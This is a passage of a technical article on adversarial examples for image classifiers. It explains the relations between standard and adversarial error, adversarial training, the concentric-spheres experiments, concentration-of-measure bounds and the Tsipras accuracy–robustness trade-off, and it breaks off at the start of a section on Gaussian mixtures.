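# Adversarial error and standard error in robust classifiers, and the model capacity that robustness requires

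## How standard error, adversarial error and capacity are defined

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "ship". Machine learning produces classifiers by fitting a model to labelled examples, and researchers usually judge the result by how often it errs on new examples of the same kind. That measure can miss a serious weakness, which is that a small alteration to an input can make the classifier's answer wrong. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (*Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, 2018) credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with drawing wide attention to this weakness in 2014, using pairs of images that look the same to a person but that a neural network puts in different classes. The altered image in such a pair is an adversarial example. A classifier is robust if small alterations seldom change its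 answer from right to wrong.

Classifiers trained to resist small alterations to their inputs tend to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and they tend to need to be larger. Whether either effect is unavoidable is harder to determine and depends a good deal on exactly what one measures.

### Standard, adversarial and boundary error

An input is a point x in d-dimensional space. For an image, each coordinate is the brightness of one colour at one pixel. CIFAR-10, a widely used test set with ten classes, consists of 32-by-32 colour photographs, so d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. A classifier f divides this space into decision regions, one for each label. The decision boundary is the surface where the assigned label changes.

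Suppose that inputs and their labels come from some probability distribution, and write (X, Y) for a random pair. Then

standard error of f = P[ f(X) ≠ Y ].

The Bayes classifier assigns each input x its most probable label, which gives it the lowest possible standard error. This error can still be above zero because the same input can occur with different labels.

Now let an adversary move the input by a distance of at most ε, the perturbation radius:

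adversarial error of f = P[ some x′ with ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ Y ].

The adversary may also leave the input alone, so this can never be less than the standard error. The difference comes from inputs that f classifies correctly but that lie too close to the decision boundary:

boundary error of f = P[ f(X) = Y, and some x′ with ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ Y ].

To see that nothing else contributes, take all the inputs that count towards the adversarial error and sort them by whether f gets the unaltered input right. If f gets it wrong, the input counts already, with x′ = X. If f gets it right, the input counts only when an allowed change carries it into another region. The two groups do not overlap, and together they cover every case. Hence

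adversarial error = standard error + boundary error.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) stated this identity in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* and used it to build TRADES, a training method that penalises the two terms separately. The identity is exact for every classifier, distribution and radius. For small ε, the boundary error is roughly the probability that an input falls in a thin strip along the decision boundary, so some later work treats it as a kind of length. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, use a variant of boundary error that also counts misclassified inputs near the boundary. They use it because it depends only on where the inputs fall, not on their labels, but adding it to the standard error can overstate the adversarial error.

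In a one-dimensional example, two equally likely classes, −1 and +1, have normally distributed inputs with means −1 and +1 and variance 1. The Bayes classifier predicts +1 when x is above 0. It misclassifies a +1 input when x falls more than one standard deviation below its mean, which happens 15.9% of the time. Class −1 has the same error rate by symmetry, so the standard error is 15.9%. An adversary with a radius of 0.5 can also push a +1 input across the threshold when x lies between 0 and 0.5. The adversarial error is therefore the probability of falling more than half a standard deviation below the mean, or 30.9%, and the boundary error is the difference between the two, 15.0%.

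Moving the threshold away from 0 would make both errors worse, so accuracy and robustness do not compete here. They do compete in an example from the TRADES paper by Zhang and colleagues, where inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and the label alternates between −1 and +1 on successive stripes of width ε. The Bayes classifier has a standard error of 0% but an adversarial error of 100%, because every point is within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always outputs +1 has a standard error and an adversarial error of 50%, and no classifier has a lower adversarial error.

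The adversarial error of the Bayes classifier in the striped example depends on the definition used. Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions in use, which compare the classifier's answer at x′ with its answer at x, with the true label at x, or with the true label at x′. On the stripes, the first two give an error of 100%, and the last gives 0% because the classifier's answer is the true label wherever the adversary moves the input. All three agree if the classifier is right on the unaltered inputs and no allowed change alters the true label, which is a fair assumption for photographs and small radii. Diochnos and colleagues recommend comparing with the true label at x′. The formula for adversarial error above compares with the original label, as most work on image classifiers does, and so assumes that a change of size ε should not affect the answer.

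### How to measure the size of a change

A change δ to an input has one component for each coordinate, and a norm measures the size of δ as a single number. The l2 norm is the ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared components. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value among the components, no matter how many of them reach it.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary image classifiers, gives the usual radii for CIFAR-10 as 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the usual l-infinity radius is 4/255. Each CIFAR-10 limit allows changes that the other forbids, so an adversarial error means little without its norm and radius. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the l-infinity limit but has an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times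 the l2 limit. An l2 change of 0.5 could all go into one value and move it by half its range, which is far more than 8/255.

### Adversarial training

Counting errors gives a training procedure nothing to follow, since a tiny change to the model usually leaves the count where it was. Training instead lowers a smooth substitute, the loss L. The common choice is the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training examples small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the adversary inside the average:

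minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner problem, finding the worst change to a given image for the current weights, has no exact solution that is practical for large networks. Projected gradient descent approximates one. It starts at a random point within the allowed distance of x and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. In the l-infinity case it then moves every value by a fixed step α in the harmful direction:

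xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

The projection Π moves any value that is more than ε from the original back to the limit, and the procedure repeats. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

The outer problem is then ordinary training on the altered images with their original labels. Each update computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The search for changes that raise the loss then starts again on the next batch. By Danskin's theorem, this gradient is the correct one for lowering the adversarial loss if the loss is smooth and the inner search finds the true maximum. Common networks don't quite meet either condition, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training. The method takes much more computation than ordinary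 training, since seven inner steps require seven extra gradient computations before each weight update. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), describes a family of faster variants that take a single inner step.

### Why attacks and certificates give different numbers

The same search can also test a finished network. If it finds a change that produces a wrong answer, that input definitely counts toward the adversarial error, but if it finds none, a better search might still succeed. An attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the adversarial error, aside from the chance variation of any finite test set.

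The gap appears when researchers run several attacks on the same network. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests for adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. A small network, ResNet-18, had a standard error of 17.1%. Its adversarial error was 48.2% under ten steps of projected gradient descent, 49.7% under a hundred steps and 53.3% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The network was equally robust in every test, and the measured error rose because the later attacks were better at finding inputs that it misclassifies.

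To certify an input, a verifier tries to prove that no allowed change can alter the classifier's answer. One method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with the interval it may occupy and carries the intervals through the network layer by layer. The input is proved safe if the lowest possible score for the right label exceeds the highest possible score for every other label. The intervals also cover combinations of values that no real input could produce, so the proof can fail for an input that is in fact safe. Counting every unproved input as an error therefore gives an upper bound on the adversarial error. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, and notes that the first can never be below the second.

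Ordinary adversarial training tends to produce networks for which verifiers give loose bounds. Researchers can instead train networks to be provably robust, but the best of these still combine accuracy and robustness less well than networks whose robustness has been tested only with attacks, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). Most published figures for large image classifiers are therefore lower bounds on adversarial error, and a stronger attack may raise them.

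### Four measures of capacity

Capacity is the richness of the set of functions that a family of models can represent, and theorists and experimenters measure it in different ways.

- The number of parameters, p, is the count of adjustable weights.
- Width is the number of units in a layer of a neural network, or of filters in a layer that processes images. Doubling the width of two neighbouring layers roughly quadruples the weights between them. Mądry and colleagues varied width in their experiments on network size.
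- VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3.
- Running time is the number of computing steps, usually as a function of d. It can refer to the time a classifier needs to give an answer, or to the time an algorithm needs to find the classifier.

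Different measures of capacity do not always increase together. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have d + 1 parameters and a VC dimension of d + 1, but classifiers that answer +1 when sin(wx) is positive have a single parameter, w, and an infinite VC dimension. A proof that robustness requires more capacity by one measure may therefore not hold for another.

### Three questions about a robust classifier

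A trained network's fragility does not directly imply that robustness was impossible or that the network was too small. There are three questions to ask, and their answers can differ for the same data.

If there is no limit on the model, whether a robust classifier exists depends only on the data and the radius. On the stripes of width ε, no classifier has robust accuracy above 50%. If inputs of different classes always lie more than 2ε apart, a robust classifier exists, because it can give every point within ε of an input that input's label without conflict.

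A model of a given size may be unable to represent a robust classifier even when one exists. Mądry and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a drawing, and a version with three points is easy to check. Two inputs of class A lie at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and one input of class B lies at (0, 1). The horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the classes. If an adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.6, each point becomes a square 1.2 wide. The squares do not overlap, so a robust classifier exists, but its boundary must bend. A straight line with both A squares on one side would also have the whole segment between their tops on that side, and this segment runs through the B square at height 0.6.

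A model large enough to represent a robust classifier may still be fragile after training, because there are too few examples to identify the robust rule or because finding it takes too long. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why known methods produced fragile classifiers: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The list does not include model size, although a model too small to represent a robust classifier cannot learn one, even with good data and a good algorithm.

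### The gap in standard error

Much of this work began with the observation that adversarially trained image classifiers have had higher standard error than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary models on four benchmarks. Where a figure for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture was available, the adversarially trained models averaged 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points more standard error, depending on the benchmark. A few had lower standard error than their nearest ordinary counterpart, by at most 0.4 points. The figures for ordinary models come from other groups' training runs, so small differences in either direction do not mean much.

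Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, compared two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally on CIFAR-10 and one trained adversarially at an l2 radius of 0.5. The standard error was 4.75% for the first and 9.17% for the second. They then attacked 100 test images that both networks classified correctly, using the same radius of 0.5. The attack succeeded on all 100 images for the normally trained network and on 28 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarial error is therefore 100% for the first network and at least about 34.6% for the second, of which about 25.4 percentage points are boundary error. Adversarial training removed most of the boundary error but nearly doubled the standard error.

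## Two concentric spheres: very low standard error with mistakes close to every point

The distribution that photographs come from has no known formula, which makes it hard to explain why a network with low standard error on them is so easy to fool. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, therefore built a task whose data distribution is known exactly. (A later version of the paper is titled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*.) Each input is drawn uniformly from one of two spheres centered at the origin, with radii 1.0 and 1.3. The two spheres are equally likely, and the label records which one the point lies on. The main experiments use dimension d = 500.

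A robust classifier exists for this task. Comparing the length of the input with 1.15 gives a standard error of zero, and an adversary who moves points by less than 0.15 in l2 cannot cause a mistake. A computer can also generate unlimited examples.

### A network with no errors in 20 million tests

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. They trained it on 50 million points, none of them repeated. The network made no errors on 10 million new test points from each sphere, so its standard error is probably below 1 in 10 million.

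Searching for errors deliberately required an attack that could not change the correct answer. The attack was projected gradient descent with a different projection, which rescales the point to its original length after each step and so puts it back on its sphere. Every point the search visits has the same correct label as the starting point and is just as probable under the data distribution, so the competing definitions of adversarial error all give the same result here.

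The nearest error the search found was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, while two random points on that sphere are typically about 1.41 apart. If the search may also enter the gap between the spheres, the mean distance falls to about 0.08, roughly half the 0.15 distance to the ideal boundary.

Two-dimensional slices through the input space show how this can happen. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary nearly coincides with the ideal sphere of radius 1.15. In a slice that contains a direction found by the attack, the boundary is badly warped, and the network confidently classifies some points more than 2 units from the origin as belonging to the inner sphere. Random sampling almost never hits such directions in 500 dimensions. It is much more likely to hit them in low dimensions, where the errors disappear. The same kind of network made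 no visible errors for d = 2 after training on only 100 points, and the highest dimension at which the attack found no errors was about d = 60.

### How wrong coefficients average out

A ReLU network's boundary is too complicated to analyse exactly, so Gilmer and colleagues also studied a simpler one. Their quadratic network has a single hidden layer, squares the value of each hidden unit, adds up the squares, multiplies the sum by a learned number and adds another. After a suitable rotation of the axes, which changes nothing about the spheres, its boundary is the set of points z with

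α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α_d z_d² = 1.

This is an ellipsoid centred on the origin, and the network assigns points inside it to the inner sphere. On the inner sphere, the squares z₁², …, z_d² add up to 1, so the left-hand side is a weighted average of the coefficients. If a coefficient exceeds 1, the network misclassifies the points where the inner sphere meets that coefficient's axis. On the outer sphere, the squares add up to 1.3² = 1.69, so a coefficient below 1/1.69 ≈ 0.59 causes errors in the same way. The network makes no errors exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1.

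A network with 1,000 hidden units reached such a perfect solution when trained on a stream of 50 million new points. When trained on a fixed set of one million points, it did not, although it again made no errors on 20 million test points. Most of its 500 coefficients were outside the allowed interval, but the paper gives two different counts and error estimates. The current text gives 325 coefficients and an estimated standard error of about 10⁻²⁰, which an appendix figure repeats. Another figure's caption gives 394 coefficients and 10⁻¹¹, as did the text of an earlier version.

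The estimates come from the central limit theorem. A random point on the inner sphere is a vector of independent standard normal numbers u₁, …, u_d divided by its length, so the network misclassifies it when the sum of (αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² is positive. For large d this sum is roughly normal, with mean m = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and variance s² = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)². Hence

standard error on the inner sphere ≈ Φ(m/s),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. Gilmer and colleagues warn that the approximation may be poor so far out in the tail.

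Suppose that 250 coefficients equal 1.1 and the other 250 equal 0.5. All 500 are wrong, but m = −100 and s ≈ 11.4, so the estimated error on the inner sphere is Φ(−8.8), or about 10⁻¹⁸, and the estimate for the outer sphere is lower still. (An exact calculation gives far smaller numbers.) A point on the inner sphere is misclassified only if more than five sixths of its squared length falls in the first 250 coordinates. Random points split almost evenly between the two halves and almost never reach that threshold. An adversary can move a typical point there by rotating it 21 degrees, a distance of about 0.36.

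Gilmer and colleagues started a quadratic network at a perfect solution, with all its coefficients inside the allowed interval, and trained it on the usual cross-entropy loss. The average loss kept falling, but within 1,000 steps the worst-case loss had risen and adversarial examples had appeared. This can happen because pushing a few coefficients outside the interval can make the network more confident on typical points, which lowers the average loss.

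A network can be wide enough to pass any practical test of accuracy but too narrow to avoid adversarial examples. For spheres in d dimensions, a quadratic network with h hidden units can have at most h non-zero coefficients, so it needs at least d units to be perfect. Gilmer and colleagues trained one with 1,000 units on spheres in 2,000 dimensions, half the necessary width. At least 1,000 of its coefficients were therefore zero, yet its estimated standard error was 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer. They also calculated that a classifier for d = 3,000 can ignore half of the coordinates and still err on only about one in 10¹⁴ inputs.

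### The bound on the distance to an error

Perhaps a better training method could keep the same tiny error rate but move the errors out of reach. Gilmer and colleagues proved that there is a limit to this. If a classifier of any kind misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the mean distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d.

The proof first finds how to place a set of errors of a given size so that it lies as far as possible, on average, from the rest of the sphere. By an isoperimetric inequality from 1977, the best shape is a spherical cap, meaning all points above a certain height, like the region around a pole.

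The height of a random point on the sphere is one coordinate of a random unit vector. For large d, this coordinate is nearly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, so most of the sphere is very close to the equator. A cap that contains a share μ of the sphere begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d, which is also roughly its distance from a typical point. For μ = 1% and d = 500, this distance is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10.

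The same inequality gives a minimum adversarial error at any radius, since a cap has the smallest neighbourhood of any set with the same area. The table shows this minimum for the inner sphere with d = 500 and ε = 0.15, the radius at which the ideal classifier is only just safe.

| Standard error on the inner sphere | Largest possible mean distance to an error | Smallest possible adversarial error at ε = 0.15 |
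|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | about 85% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 | about 36% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.21 | about 8% |

Increasing the distance to the nearest mistake from 0.10 to 0.21 requires a standard error several thousand times smaller. On this data set, a classifier must be extremely accurate to be robust, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict.

Gilmer and colleagues also compared the bound with three trained architectures, which were the quadratic network, the ReLU network with two hidden layers, and a ReLU network with eight layers of 2,000 units and more than 29 million parameters. They varied the amount of training data from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply and measured each network several times during training, while it still made enough errors to count. All three architectures came close to the bound, which is reached when all the errors lie in a single cap. A few networks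 seemed to beat it slightly, which the paper attributes to measurement noise. The attack can also miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be somewhat shorter than the measured ones. Even so, there is little sign that these networks had unusually bad boundaries for their error rates, so the question that remains for the spheres is why the networks made any errors at all.

### Ways to solve the spheres

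The bound does not constrain a classifier with zero error. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, give the example of thresholding the length at 1.15, which has zero adversarial error for changes smaller than 0.15. They also show how to make any accurate classifier more robust without knowing such a rule. Their method randomly divides the input space into small cells and gives each cell the label that the original classifier assigns to most of the data in it. On the spheres, it turns a classifier with standard error δ into one with adversarial error of at most 2δ plus a term proportional to ε × d. This guarantee is useful only when the radius ε is well below 1/d, which is 0.002 in 500 dimensions.

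A classifier that makes some errors can still be robust if its error rate μ shrinks exponentially as the dimension d grows. Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) then grows like √d and cancels the √d in the bound, so the permitted distance no longer shrinks. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) gives a method that achieves this, using the fact that distances between random points hardly vary in high dimensions. Two points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and two on different spheres about 1.64. If all training points less than about 1.49 apart are linked, the inner sphere becomes a single dense cluster and every outer point stands alone. A new point is classified by whether it joins the cluster, and moving it by up to 0.0375 almost never changes the result. That distance is only a quarter of what the ideal rule can withstand,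 but the method needs only a modest number of examples. Classifying each point by its nearest training example fails on the outer sphere, because outer points are closer to inner points than to one another.

Chetan and Kwatra (2022), in *Distance Learner*, trained a neural network to predict how far a point is from each class's sphere instead of which class it belongs to, using extra training points moved off the spheres by known amounts. For spheres of dimension 50 placed inside a 500-dimensional space, this network was far more robust than an ordinary classifier and about as robust as adversarially trained ones. Their attacks could leave the spheres, so the result mostly concerns errors in the empty space around the data, which in this set-up has 450 more dimensions than the spheres.

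The spheres can also reveal weaknesses in certified training, which aims to produce classifiers that are provably robust. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) compared a certified method with adversarial training on spheres in only 10 dimensions, using 500 training examples and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. The certified method trains on an enlarged set of possible network outputs so that it can guarantee the result. As the spheres got closer together, its standard error rose to as much as 30 percentage points above that of adversarial training, and its adversarial error to as much as 35 points above. Adversarial training did better with the same network and data, so the gap was due to the enlarged set rather than the size of the network.

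### Impossibility results for other distributions

The geometry behind the bound extends beyond spheres to many other high-dimensional distributions, where any set of non-negligible probability lies close to almost every point. Mathematicians call this property concentration of measure, or isoperimetry when they state it as an inequality. The law of robustness also relies on it to limit how smooth a network can be.

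*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) reports that, for strings of d bits, Diochnos and colleagues showed that an adversary can raise the error from 1% to 50% by flipping a number of bits proportional to √d. In 2018, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody extended the argument to a wider class of distributions and to attacks that tamper with the training data. The same year, Fawzi and colleagues derived limits for images that a generative model produces from random normal vectors.

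Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that even a classifier with zero standard error cannot always escape. Their classes share one space, which may be a sphere or the cube of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of that space. The other half or more lies within a short distance of nearly everything, so nearly every point of the class is either misclassified already or within ε of another class's region. Only a small volume is safe. If the class could crowd into that volume it would escape, so the theorem multiplies the volume by the highest density the class reaches. On the unit sphere, the share of the class that is misclassified or vulnerable is at least

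1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2),

where V is the peak density relative to a uniform spread.

For two classes that each fill one hemisphere evenly, V = 2. With d = 500 and ε = 0.15, at least 99.5% of points are vulnerable, even though a classifier that splits the sphere at the equator has no standard error. As with the stripes, this classifier would also have no adversarial error under a definition that compares its answer with the true label at the altered point.

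For the cube in any dimension, their inequality implies that at least Φ(√(2π) · ε) of the volume lies within l2 distance ε of any region that fills half the cube. With ε = 0.5, the usual l2 radius for CIFAR-10, this is 89%. If the images of some class were spread evenly over the cube, at least 89% of them would be misclassified or vulnerable whenever the classifier assigned no more than half the cube to that class. The guarantee is much weaker for l-infinity changes. For example, the region of images whose first pixel value is below 0.5 grows by only 8/255 of the cube's volume when the adversary may change each value by 8/255.

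Real images are far from evenly spread. If a class kept every pixel value within half of its range, its density could reach 2 to the power d, and the bound would be useless. Shafahi and colleagues also show that high dimension alone does not make a task vulnerable. They enlarged the 28-by-28 handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard dataset, by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b copies. This makes each image's l2 norm b times larger, along with the change needed to fool the best possible classifier, so that classifier is equally robust relative to the image's norm. The results for adversarially trained networks matched this prediction. But networks for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values per image, were far easier to fool than networks for digits enlarged to 3,136 values. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10's photographs, which makes each class less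 concentrated.

### How much of this applies to images

Gilmer and colleagues checked whether a bound like theirs could explain the errors of networks on MNIST. They looked for a set that contains 1% of the images but lies as far as possible from the others, and chose a half-space along the direction in which the images vary most. The mean l2 distance from the test images to this half-space was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had a standard error of 0.7% and a mean distance to the nearest error of 1.3. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a standard error of 1.4% and an estimated mean distance of 5.0, though a better attack might lower that estimate. Any theorem that limited the mean distance to the nearest error for a 1% error rate on MNIST would have to allow at least 6.59, so geometry alone does not force errors to be as close as 1.3.

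*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) makes the same point on the sphere itself. If only one of two classes is concentrated near a pole of a sphere in 100 dimensions, a small change can push all of its points into the other class, but if both classes are concentrated on small, separate parts of the sphere, a plane between them gives a robust classifier. Photographs may well be concentrated in this way, since they probably lie near thin, structured surfaces in the space of all pixel values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the bound for spheres probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The evidence from MNIST supports that view, though MNIST is an easy data set and the same test on photographs could give a different result.

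### Errors in random noise

There is a way to use the geometry without knowing the distribution of photographs: add noise whose distribution one does know. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, took a correctly classified image and added independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. If the classifier's errors fill a half-space and it misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, the nearest error is at a distance of exactly

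−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

from the clean image. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, this is 0.23. The noise itself is much longer, because it touches all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and its typical length is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. A classifier that fails on one noisy image in a hundred therefore has an error more than 20 times closer to the original than the noisy images are.

Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors and then used an attack to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. In one exception, an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the formula predicted an error of a particular kind at a distance of 0.25 and the attack found one at 0.19, but an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error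 at 0.024. For noisy images, the isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions proves that half of all noisy copies lie within the predicted distance of an error, whatever the classifier, and the five networks tested came close to this limit.

These results suggest that a network must make fewer errors on noisy images to become robust, and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced these errors. An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception, because it resisted small changes better but did not improve on noisy images. Training directly on noisy images does not easily solve the problem. With σ = 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

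Ford and colleagues see no conflict between their argument and the higher standard error of adversarially trained networks. Their argument concerns errors on noisy images, and a network can make fewer of those while making more on clean images. Theorems that tie adversarial error to standard error may also hold for photographs without affecting present networks, if these networks are still far from the limit. A network that makes fewer errors in noise can still make more under other disturbances. On CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, the ordinary network classified 85.7% correctly and the adversarially trained one 55.3%.

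## One reliable feature and many weak ones: a task where accuracy and robustness conflict

On the concentric spheres, one simple rule is both perfectly accurate and robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task for which no such rule exists. They state their results in terms of standard accuracy and adversarial accuracy, each of which is 100% minus the corresponding error.

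The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features. The first feature is reliable and equals y with probability q and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With q = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 is much more informative, because its mean is 0.03y and its standard deviation is only 0.01. Its sign is wrong only when the average deviates from its mean by more than three standard deviations in the direction of the wrong label. A classifier that uses this average therefore has a standard accuracy of 99.87%, compared with 95% for one that uses only the reliable feature.

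Now suppose an adversary can change each feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06, an l-infinity limit. Moving every weak feature by 0.06 against the label changes its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the averaging classifier's accuracy drops from 99.87% to 0.13%. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, and its accuracy stays at 95%. Under attack, averaging is less accurate than the reliable feature once ε exceeds about 0.45η.

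### Why no classifier can do both

A cleverer combination of the features does not escape the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then for any ε of at least 2η

adversarial accuracy ≤ δ · q/(1 − q).

The proof uses the attack just described, which gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. Let A be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose reliable feature is right, and B its error rate on those whose reliable feature is wrong. Then

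standard error = qA + (1 − q)B.

Consider an attacked input whose reliable feature is right. It has the same distribution as an unaltered input of the other class whose reliable feature is wrong. On those unaltered inputs the classifier gives the other class's label with probability 1 − B, so on the attacked input it gives the correct label with probability only B. By the same reasoning, it is right with probability A on attacked inputs whose reliable feature is wrong. Hence

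accuracy under this attack = qB + (1 − q)A.

If the standard error is at most δ, multiplying both the error and δ by q/(1 − q) gives q²A/(1 − q) + qB ≤ δq/(1 − q). Since q is at least one half, q²/(1 − q) is at least 1 − q, so the left-hand side is at least the accuracy under attack, which is therefore at most δq/(1 − q).

The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so the theorem applies equally to linear classifiers, neural networks of any size and the Bayes classifier. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) lists it among results on linear classifiers.

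For q = 0.95, the ceiling on adversarial accuracy is 95% for a classifier with 95% standard accuracy, and each further percentage point of standard accuracy lowers it by 19 points. It is 76% at a standard accuracy of 96% and 19% at 99%. No classifier has an adversarial accuracy above 95%, which the reliable feature achieves by itself. More data or a larger model would not help, because the rule that everyone would like to have does not exist. (Nakkiran replied in 2019 with tasks where a classifier can be both accurate and robust, but only if it is more complex.)

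A second theorem describes the linear classifier that training finds. Tsipras and colleagues considered a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to leave a margin between the classes, with η at least 4/√d and q at most 0.975. With unlimited data, ordinary training gives a standard accuracy above 99% and an adversarial accuracy below 1% at ε = 2η. Adversarial training at that radius gives weight only to the reliable feature, so both accuracies equal q. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the average margin but lets the adversary subtract ε, which is twice as much, so using the feature does more harm than good.

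### Experiments on images

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers. They adversarially trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 at several l-infinity radii and used projected gradient descent to attack each version at the radius it was trained on. The same network had 92.2% standard accuracy after ordinary training.

| Radius | Adversarial accuracy after ordinary training | Standard accuracy after adversarial training | Adversarial accuracy after adversarial training |
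|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1.0% | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 0.1% | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 79.6% | 41.9% |

Training on an equal mix of clean and altered images at 8/255 raised standard accuracy from 79.6% to 84.7% but lowered adversarial accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%. On MNIST, adversarial training did not reduce standard accuracy at a radius of 0.1 and reduced it by about two points at 0.3. With very few training images, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST.

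The theorem could explain these losses, but so could a shortage of data, too small a network or an imperfect training method. An experiment with linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens tests the explanation more directly. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that correlated very weakly with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels below a certain correlation. Tsipras and colleagues then used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. With few pixels, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one, and adding weaker pixels made it more accurate but less robust. (Their accuracy figures for the adversarially trained classifier contain a mistake, since the adversarial accuracy on test images, 74.65%, is higher than the standard accuracy, 70.05%.)

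Tsipras and colleagues argue that robust deep networks learn different features from ordinary ones. When they computed how the loss changes with each pixel, the most influential pixels followed edges and other visible structure in adversarially trained networks but looked like noise in ordinary networks. When they attacked robust networks at radii much larger than those used in training, the altered images often resembled the newly predicted class. The same attack on ordinary networks produced images that just looked noisy. These pictures show that the two kinds of network respond to different patterns, but not that the patterns a robust network ignores help to predict the label, as the theorem's explanation requires.

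### Normally distributed classes: when the two best classifiers coincide

The conflict can be much milder. In a Gaussian mixture, each class has normally distributed inputs, and theorists can often calculate both the Bayes classifier and the classifier with the lowest adversarial error. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) calculated both in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* for two classes with means +μ and −μ, variance 1 in every direction and an l2 adversary.

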